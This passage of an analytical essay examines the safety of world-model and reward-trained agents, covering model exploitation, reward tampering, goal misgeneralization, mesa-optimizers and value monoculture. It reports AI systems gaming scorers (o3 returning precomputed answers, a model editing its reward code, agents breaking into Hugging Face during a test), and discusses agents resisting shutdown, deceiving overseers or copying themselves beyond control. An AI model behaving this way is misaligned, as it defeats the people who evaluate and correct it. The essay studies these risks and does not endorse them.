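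Other robots have coped with much larger changes. In 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The model did better in new homes as its training data covered more homes, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. This fits the taxi result, where more varied training also helped the system cope with change.

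Predicting video may also help. Nvidia researchers reported in 2026 that DreamZero, the world action model, generalized more than twice as well to new tasks and surroundings as leading policies that don't predict video. But the systems also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting video.

A world model can also help predict where a robot will fail. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team (2025) used Veo, a video generator, to simulate robots working with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. They compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The simulation predicted which versions would do better and which kinds of change would hurt performance most.

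This test gave policies relatively little opportunity to exploit Veo's errors. It involved only eight policies, and the largest of eight standard normal errors averages only about 1.4. None of the policies had trained inside the simulation. A policy that practiced there for millions of steps would have far more chances to find Veo's mistakes.

### Restricting the planner

Engineers can reduce exploitation by estimating where the model is unreliable. A common method is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task from different starting weights. If five networks predict that a box will slide 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 centimeters, the planner can probably rely on them. If they predict 1, 9, 4, 7 and 2, the situation is probably unfamiliar.

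In 2018, Chua and colleagues combined an ensemble with frequent replanning in PETS. On a simulated running task, it matched a leading model-free method with about an eighth of the experience. But the networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. If that data includes no examples of ice, they may all predict that the car will stop in time.

The planner can then subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

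adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while plan B has a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5. If the planner subtracts λ times the uncertainty from each reward, with λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are 6 and 6.5, so it picks B. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) uses this approach for agents that learn only from recordings. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from recorded behavior serves a similar purpose without an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

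The right λ is hard to choose. A low value can still let the planner exploit the model's errors, and a high one makes the agent avoid anything new, including better ways of doing its job. The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong, and a planner that searches long enough may find plans for which the model overestimates the reward and underestimates the uncertainty. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly noted that uncertainty estimates in earlier models help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem.

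Avoiding uncertainty also conflicts with exploration. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding an agent for visiting places where its model predicts badly, because data from those places would improve the model. A sensible compromise is to encourage exploration where mistakes do little harm, such as in a padded test room, and penalize uncertainty everywhere else. This works only as far as the test room resembles the places where the robot will work.

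Another approach is to keep rollouts short. Janner and colleagues (2019) started many brief imagined rollouts from states the agent had visited in the real environment, so errors had little time to grow. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. However, short rollouts rely on a learned critic to estimate the rewards that come after the rollout ends, and the critic can also be wrong.

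Frequent replanning keeps small errors from building up, but it helps much less with an error that repeats. If a robot's model represents a glass door as an open doorway, the robot will plan a route through the glass each time it replans. To stop doing this, it has to learn from the collision.

### Adapting after deployment

An agent can adapt to some changes without adjusting its weights. Zhu points out that even an agent that sees the current state perfectly can use its history, because past events reveal which environment it is in. A robot that has slipped twice can infer that the floor is wet and predict that it will slip again.

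In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The training simulations varied friction, the size of the cube and many other properties, and the hand's policy had a memory. The hand could keep working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together. The same kind of memory can help a world model predict, although this policy didn't plan with one. This kind of adaptation depends on training conditions varied enough to roughly cover the new situation.

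For larger changes, the agent has to keep learning. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended a loop of real and imagined experience for harder tasks, like the one Dreamer later used. The loop gives the model data about situations the agent reaches because of the model's errors. If a controller tries to make a fireball vanish in the real game, the next version of the model can learn that the trick doesn't work.

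DayDreamer, a 2022 project by Wu and colleagues, tested this loop on physical robots. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour, without a simulator, and then learned within ten minutes to withstand pushes or get back on its feet. A robot arm lost much of its skill when sunrise changed the lighting, but recovered within hours of further training. These are good results for world models, though the robots could fall over or drop things while learning without doing much harm.

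Continuing to learn for years is harder. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In one experiment, each task was to distinguish two kinds of image. A network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear network could achieve. The network had become worse at learning, a problem called *loss of plasticity*, since the later tasks were no harder than the early ones.

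Dohare and colleagues found that many units in such networks had stopped responding to any input, the weights had grown large, and the remaining units carried less varied information. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm also became worse at adapting when the researchers repeatedly changed the friction under a simulated walking robot.

One solution, continual backprop, estimates how much each unit contributes to the network. During training, it regularly resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to new random weights, then protects them from another reset until they have had time to learn. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks.

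The result supports Sutton's view that agents could learn throughout their lives, but the networks were small compared with current world models. The main experiments also measured how well a network learned new tasks, which it can do well while forgetting old ones. A delivery robot, for example, needs to learn this winter's icy routes without forgetting what it learned last summer.

### When the rules are exactly right

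Go helps separate the failures of world models from those of learned systems in general. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns much as AlphaZero did, and its search uses the real rules, so it always predicts the board correctly after any sequence of moves.

The Go program KataGo has a severe weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick, which also worked against other leading Go programs.

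More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Its network probably misjudges whether these rings are safe, so the search keeps returning to moves that only look good. A better model of the rules would have made no difference, though KataGo arguably had a faulty model of its opponent, since it learned by playing against itself and its search assumes an opponent with the same judgment.

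Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defenses:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The improved program defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained attacker with a larger ring beat a later version in 56% of games, even when that version searched very deeply. Another attacker found a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.
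- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search depth.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. Ring attacks beat that program too.

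With the defenses, known attacks mostly stopped working, and new ones became harder to carry out against deeper search. But each defended program learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general idea, which a person can explain to a beginner in a few minutes. Go should be one of the easiest places to fix this kind of problem, because the rules never change, the possible moves are limited, and a program can generate as many games as its developers' budget allows.

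Weak performance in unfamiliar situations and loss of plasticity are problems for learned systems in general. Errors can also build up over time without a world model, as when policies trained to copy human demonstrations drift away from them. A changed environment can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, which better predictions would not fix. World-model agents are unusual mainly because they search for actions that score well in a learned simulation, so they can find and act on its errors even without an opponent. A monolithic design may add to this risk because the planner, the critic and the policy all use the same latent state. If the encoder leaves a pane of glass out of that state, none of the three is likely to account for it.

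An agent with an explicit world model can compare what it predicted with what happened, and slow down or ask for help when the difference is large. A policy alone lacks this warning signal. LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported, and a delivery robot could use a similar jump to detect a wet floor. But the signal doesn't work for anything the encoder has discarded, and it comes too late if the first unexpected event is itself the accident, such as a fall down the stairs.

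## Whether a cost or reward can fix what the agent wants

A robot that perfectly predicts the results of its actions can still do harm, because predictions don't determine which result it should prefer. In LeCun's design, the cost determines that, and he considers this a major safety advantage. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He said the same in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where his example of systems that rely on fine-tuning was language models.

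Developers make a language model safer by training it further on examples of good behavior. This makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't rule them out, and users keep finding prompts that produce them. LeCun's planner compares predicted outcomes and carries out the plan with the lowest cost. If injuring someone has a cost of 1,000 and no harmless plan has a cost above 50, the planner won't choose a plan that the world model predicts will injure someone, whatever the user typed. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous".

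LeCun's own architecture doesn't quite fit the claim that the agent is controllable because it can act only by minimizing a cost that its designers wrote. In Mode-1 the policy reacts without using the cost, so a habitual action can break a rule that the planner would have followed. The configurator can also reduce the weight on a safety term. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun doesn't specify what the guardrail terms would be.

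### A route the camera can't judge

Suppose a hospital robot rates each route by adding its travel cost to an estimate of how uncomfortable the route makes people. A network produces the estimate by detecting tense faces in the camera image. The robot has to get past a patient in a corridor.

| Route | Travel cost | Predicted reading | Total the planner compares | Real discomfort | Total the designers intended |
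|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the patient's view | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Close behind the patient | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The planner picks the route behind the patient, which frightens them. This differs from model exploitation because the world model correctly predicts a reading of 0. The camera can't see the patient's face, so the reading will be 0, and a more accurate model would lead to the same choice.

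In his 2026 slides, LeCun describes actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests fixed limits that a short route can't outweigh. But a limit wouldn't help here, because if the reading had to stay below 2, the robot would have to reject the considerate route but could still take the alarming one.

A better planner finds such plans more often. If one route in 20 has a blind spot like this, a planner that compares five random routes has a 23% chance of including at least one such route, and a planner that compares 50 has a 92% chance. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found a similar pattern in trained agents in 2022. One of their traffic simulations rewarded high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Larger networks learned to stop cars from joining the highway, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast.

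Designers can fix a loophole once they know about it. If they count the discomfort as 6 whenever no face is visible, the route behind the patient has a cost of 8, so the robot stays in view. But the planner may find a route past a bright window, where glare hides the patient's expression and the network classifies it as calm. A few corrections like this may be enough for a robot that only drives along corridors, but an agent that can do almost anything has far more loopholes to find.

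### Byrnes on the missing social drives

Steven Byrnes works full time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argued that nobody knows how to write the social part of the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper mentions drives such as enjoying people's company and finding their pain unpleasant, but it doesn't explain how a program would compute them.

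Byrnes tries to fill in the details of how designers could build the intrinsic cost module. People could score clips of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. Designers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, freeze it, and put it in the module. But a robot could strap people to beds and keep them on a heroin drip, so that they thanked it constantly. The network's prediction might reflect top scores for company, joy and praise, with no sign of pain. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, though not necessarily this exact one, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

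His second objection is that the critic learns from the costs of past situations, but an agent able to invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic underestimates the cost of a few of these plans, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find them. The agent would then act on the critic's error even if the intrinsic cost were perfect.

A commenter on the post objected that LeCun's cost module reads latent states, not raw video. This helps with some loopholes, because a latent state can include the patient even when the robot is passing behind them and can't see their face. Byrnes replied that the score network could still misjudge unfamiliar states, and that people would find latent states harder to label than video. He also raised the problem that the cost has to stay fixed while the latent states change as the world model learns, so a feature that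 once meant "someone is upset" might later mean something else. I think LeCun's paper leaves this problem open.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture. Another commenter proposed slowing changes to the world model enough for the cost module and the people overseeing it to keep up, but this would rule out the constant learning Sutton wants.

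Some of the other drives LeCun proposes may make the agent harder to control. If a low battery raises the agent's cost and people might not recharge it, the agent has a reason to secure its own power supply. The problem would remain without the battery term, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interruptions, a pattern called *instrumental convergence*. For example, an agent designing a better solar cell has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then finish the design.

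Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people have innate drives and are often kind. But he notes that kindness might depend on growing up with a human body among other people, which would be impractical for a machine. In LeCun's defense, his whole paper is a sketch. Byrnes answers that this gap differs from the others, because filling those in first would produce a capable agent that doesn't care about people.

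### Rewards that adapt to the user

Byrnes (2025) made a similar argument against Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An agent rewarded for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps could score well by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

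Byrnes considers using feedback to correct such behavior, with a network that chooses weights for 100 signals in response to the user's approval. If every combination of weights rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough, choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help. And if approval itself earns reward, the agent can gain by pressuring or deceiving the user into giving it. His argument depends on all the combinations being dangerous, which he supports with examples, not a proof.

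Developers already fix bad rewards by trial and error. When an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by circling while on fire, they could add rewards for following the course. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time, then fail once an agent can foresee its developers' corrections and plan around them. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

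Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) adds that programmers write reward functions in code, which can't rely on the common sense that a language model brings to an ordinary instruction. A language model could serve as the judge inside the reward function, and it would apply "don't frighten patients" much better than a face detector does. But the agent would then search for behavior that the judge rates too highly.

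### What LeCun, Silver and Sutton have said

None of the three has published a reward or cost function that answers Byrnes in detail. LeCun took his position before the critique. In a 2019 Facebook debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, he argued that designers would be foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also wrote in *Scientific American* that year that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. This is a good reply to the idea that any intelligent machine would crave power, but instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive.

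In recent comments, LeCun treats safety as an engineering problem. He said in a Seoul talk that recent security incidents involving AI agents had exposed weak safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test agents. The original interview appeared in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

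In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. A more secure sandbox would have prevented the damage, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it covered the world in paperclips, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent can manipulate signs of distress, as it can other signals.

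Sutton and Byrnes exchanged posts on X shortly after the 2025 critique. In his talks, Sutton has mostly questioned the need for control. He argued in 2023 that granting autonomy to advanced AI may be desirable and even necessary, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he says that people and organizations who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it. Neither argument shows how to write a reward that makes an agent care about its user.

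### Four different failures

Critics often group several problems together under the heading of a wrong goal. They have different causes, and explicit planning affects them differently.

| Failure | Example in the hospital robot | Effect of explicit planning |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written cost | The discomfort reading is 0 when no face is visible | Can make it worse |
| Tampering with the signal | The robot deletes the discomfort term or covers its camera | Can remove the incentive to change the cost, but leaves the incentive to fool the sensors |
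| Goal misgeneralization | The critic learns to favor one corridor because training trips always ended there | Helps within the rollout but not beyond it |
| A learned part with its own objective | A module steers the robot toward something its designers never chose | Probably makes it less likely |

A cost can be wrong even when the sensors work. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. If designers reward the hospital robot for staying near nurses because nurses usually know where help is needed, the robot may follow a nurse to lunch instead of going where it is needed.

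### Tampering with the signal

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguished between changing the reward function and corrupting its inputs. Whether an agent has a reason to change the reward function depends on which version of that function it uses to judge future outcomes.

Suppose the robot expects to pass ten patients at a cost of 7 each, for a total of 70. If it deleted the discomfort term, it would push straight past them, with a travel cost of 1 and real discomfort of 8 each time. By the cost function it would have after the deletion, the ten trips cost 10, so deleting the term looks like a bargain. By its current cost function, they cost 90, so it should leave the term alone. The safer agent therefore minimizes

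Σ C_now(sₜ) and not Σ Cₜ(sₜ)

where C_now is the cost function at the time of planning and Cₜ is whatever function the agent will have at time t. LeCun's planner scores predicted states with its current cost module, so it can avoid this kind of tampering. This is a real point in favor of explicit planning.

The same calculation can give an agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in the cost, because the correction would make its future behavior worse as judged by the current cost. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this by planning as though its reward function will never change, but its plans then ignore changes that will happen.

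Corrupting the inputs is harder to prevent. If the robot covers its camera, the cost module stays intact but its output drops to 0. It would help to base the cost on the agent's beliefs about the patient rather than on the latest image, provided those beliefs are accurate and the cost is computed from them correctly.

An agent trained on reward won't necessarily pursue the reward signal. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Model-free training can instead produce an agent that likes pizza, because reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it. But the essay's argument covers only model-free policy training, so it is less reassuring about a planner that explicitly searches for high reward.

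### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The character starts at the left, has to avoid monsters and pits, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

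The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal. It had never earned a reward for reaching the end without the coin, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

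Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels reduced the problem considerably. This result is encouraging for cases where designers know which two goals the agent might confuse, but designers of a general agent would have to guess in advance which of the many coincidences in its training it might mistake for the goal.

In another of the paper's experiments, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys more common than chests, agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

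CoinRun's agent acted from a learned policy. A planner with a correct cost function would do better if the coin were within reach of its rollout, because the predicted state would include the coin and the cost function would account for it. A planner that predicts 15 steps ahead would turn back for a coin ten steps to the left. If the coin were 40 steps to the left, the planner's choice would depend on the critic, and a critic trained only on rewards at the right end would send the agent right.

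An agent that keeps learning would eventually discover its mistake, since it would get no reward at the end of the level. Byrnes is concerned about plans that leave no opportunity for that discovery, such as an agent copying itself to computers its developers don't control.

### A planner inside a learned part

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues used the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Its objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on. In the most worrying case, it would understand that it was in training and behave well only to avoid correction. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, may have learned only a habit of running right.

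Networks can learn to plan without a built-in planner. In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained such a network on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and it solved more levels when they gave it extra time before its first move. This suggests that the network plans internally, but it isn't evidence that the network has a hidden objective.

LeCun's design already contains a planner, so its learned parts have less need to develop one. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that built-in search might reduce the pressure toward mesa-optimization. In the comments on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, one person made a similar argument, and another replied that each module might still benefit from optimizing something to do its job. Byrnes thinks this failure is unlikely in such designs and that designers could guard against it.

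Training a world model only to match recordings does not reward it for influencing the robot's decisions. If gradients from the agent's cost also adjust the model, its forecasts may start to influence those decisions, for example by making busy corridors look worse than they are. Training the world model separately is therefore safer in this respect, even if joint training makes the agent more capable.

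### Cheating by agents trained on reward

The most recent evidence of what training on reward can do comes from language-model agents. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, the task was to write a faster program, but o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behavior matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. The model cheated even though it could evidently recognize that the user did not want this.

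Tampering with the reward itself has been much rarer. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model on tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had never been trained to do so.

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make one of METR's main measurements, the *time horizon*, hard to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider these figures robust, but a 24-fold difference suggests that cheating affected many of the longer tasks.

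These results only partly apply to the agents LeCun, Silver and Sutton propose. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and reinforcement learning then adjusts what it has learned. Byrnes argues that imitation gives it many ordinary human tendencies, including some decency, which an agent trained almost entirely on reward would lack. If he is right, the evidence from language models may understate the risk.

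The two kinds of agent also choose actions differently. A language model usually acts from habits that training has strengthened, and METR's scorer may not have been part of that training, so the model's cheating may be closer to goal misgeneralization than to a planner minimizing a faulty cost. LeCun's planner could exploit a loophole the first time it found one, without having been rewarded for it before. But its designers could also correct the cost directly, whereas a language model's designers would have to retrain it and hope that the new habit carried over to other tasks.

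LeCun's safety claim has still not been tested directly, because LeWorldModel and its successors have neither built-in drives nor a critic. A useful experiment would add both, leave a known gap in the cost function, and measure how often the agent exploits that gap as its planning time increases.

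## One set of values in many copies

If a manufacturer sells the same robot to a thousand hospitals, a gap in the robot's cost function is no longer a local problem. The worry about a "monoculture of values" in such systems combines two problems. First, a single number may poorly represent what many different people care about, even if there is only one robot. Second, copies of a system tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, which would matter even if everyone agreed on the system's values.

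### What a weighted sum can't choose

Suppose two groups of patients score three ways of running the robots at night. Plan A gets 10 from the first group and 0 from the second, plan B gets 0 and 10, and plan C gets 4 from each. Many people would choose C, because neither group ends up with nothing. A weighted sum never will. If the first group's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, the totals are

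- A: 10w
- B: 10(1 − w)
- C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores at least 5. On a graph with one group's score on each axis, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and no choice of weights gives a point below that line the highest score.

In the example, the hospital could avoid the limit by alternating between A and B. Each group would then average 5, which is better for both than C. So the limit matters most for choices that people can't split or repeat, such as where to put the only elevator.

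Other rules do select C. One maximizes the score of the worse-off group, which is 0, 0 and 4 for the three plans. Another minimizes the sum of squared shortfalls from 10, which is 100, 100 and 72. So a system that ranks plans by a single number can choose the compromise, as long as that number isn't a plain weighted sum of the scores. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of drives, but designers could make each drive grow with the square of the shortfall.

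This is harder in reinforcement learning, where the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose the first group gains a point in the morning and the second gains one in the afternoon. Both end the day with a point, but an agent rewarded for the smaller gain at each step would get 0, because one group gains nothing in each step. Designers would have to keep a running total for each group and score the totals at the end of the day.

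### Keeping the objectives separate

In "Reward Is Enough", Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and treat multi-objective learning as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. Methods that handle lists can therefore handle single rewards too, but not the other way around.

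They also argue that a single number can't represent some preferences. A hospital might want its robots to choose the safest route and consider speed only to break ties. With a limited set of routes, a very large weight on safety would produce the same choices. But if risk can vary by any amount, no weight is large enough, because two routes can differ so slightly in risk that speed still decides between them.

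Silver and colleagues could fairly answer that an agent has to pick one option in the end, and that any consistent ranking of a finite set of options can be expressed as scores. Vamplew and colleagues' own proposal uses a utility function to choose between trade-offs. Their case is more convincing as an argument for keeping the objectives separate until the agent makes that choice.

An agent that tracks comfort, speed and battery use separately can learn good behavior for several trade-offs at once. If the hospital later decides that quiet matters more at night, the agent can switch to a policy it already has. An agent that has observed only the total reward would have to learn from a new one. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system computes a set of policies, selects one and carries it out, and an overseer then reviews the result. The overseer can change the trade-off,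 order more training or add an objective that the designers forgot.

Separate objectives also give the agent a reason to ask for help. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could recognize that it doesn't know which trade-off people want, and hand over the decision or shut down safely. (If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act first and report afterward.)

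However, listing objectives separately instead of adding them into one sum does not supply an objective that nobody thought of. Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, whatever form its reward takes.

### Serving people who disagree

Someone still has to decide whose trade-off the system uses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways one model could serve people with different values. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

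| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | When a user asks whether their father should move into a care home | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | It explains the case for moving, for staying and for hiring help | Someone has to define "reasonable", and weak views can look as well supported as strong ones |
| Steerable | Answers from a requested perspective | It answers as someone who puts family duty first | It can reduce a group to a stereotype |
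| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | It recommends moving in 40% of its replies if 40% of the population would | It repeats common views even when they are harmful, and someone has to choose the population |

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which pushes a model toward the average preference. Sorensen and colleagues present evidence, partly from their own experiments, that this may reduce distributional pluralism. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also tested the models that developers use to score answers, using 25 independent human judgments for each example. These models matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality.

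Later work includes both composite and monolithic solutions. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, connects a general language model to smaller models of particular communities. It needs another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to produce the range of views. For steerable pluralism, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward models fitted to individual users.

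It can be hard to tell whether such methods have worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed an organization's way of making decisions. In one domain, models that made similarly accurate decisions differed greatly in how closely their reasoning matched the organization's. A model that decides accurately but reasons differently from the organization could give the approved answer in familiar cases and depart from the organization's values in a new one.

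All three kinds of pluralism also suit answers better than actions, because a chatbot can explain three views but a robot can take only one route past a patient. If 70% of people think a robot should knock before entering, a distributionally pluralistic robot would knock on 70% of its visits, which nobody wants. Steering works well when an action mainly affects one user, but when it affects everyone on a ward, people have to settle the trade-off another way, such as by a vote or a hospital policy.

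### Ten copies, one mistake

Copies of one system share its errors, even if its values are widely accepted. If ten independent systems each fail in 5% of cases, all ten fail together about once in 10¹³ cases. Ten copies of one system facing the same case fail together 5% of the time. The average number of failures is the same, but when the copies fail, no working system is left to detect the problem or take over.

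Even systems that aren't identical can lose most of this protection. If all ten fail on the same one case in 1,000, they will fail together at least ten billion times as often as independent systems would. Copies that face different cases are safer, since a wet floor in one hospital doesn't make a robot slip in another. The greatest danger comes from something that reaches every copy, such as a faulty update or a trick an attacker can reuse.

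Sharing a system can also make decisions worse when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a model in which two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking of the applicants or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm that both firms can buy. They proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, each firm can do better by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, even though the two firms together then hire weaker applicants than if both had used recruiters.

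For example, suppose only one of three applicants is any good. Each recruiter ranks that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the good applicant is equally likely to come second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the good applicant when it ranks that person last, which happens 15% of the time. If they use separate recruiters, they miss the good applicant only 12% of the time, because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake. But neither firm wants to give up the algorithm, because if its rival uses it, a firm has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good applicant with the algorithm and a 40.5% chance with its own recruiter.

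The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that such losses may be limited more generally. It derives a tight bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But a person whom every employer rejects can still lose a lot, even when the average loss is modest.

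Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested the hypothesis that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a base model, tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data made outcomes more alike. The results for shared base models were mixed, so a common component doesn't always have this effect.

### How alike different models are

Buying from different companies may not help as much as it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

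| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so capable models all give the same ones. Shared errors make one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a language model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A guardrail such as Bengio's could miss an agent's mistakes in the same way.

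They also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable.

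The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. With a single shared model, the applicants who received offers received more of them, so on average they got jobs they liked better. Applying to many firms also helped less. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as one who applied to a single firm, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each company. The latest models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, which suggests that accuracy can matter more than diversity.

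Jiang and colleagues looked for the same kind of similarity in open-ended writing. They gave more than 70 language models 100 requests with many possible good answers and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They then turned the replies into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

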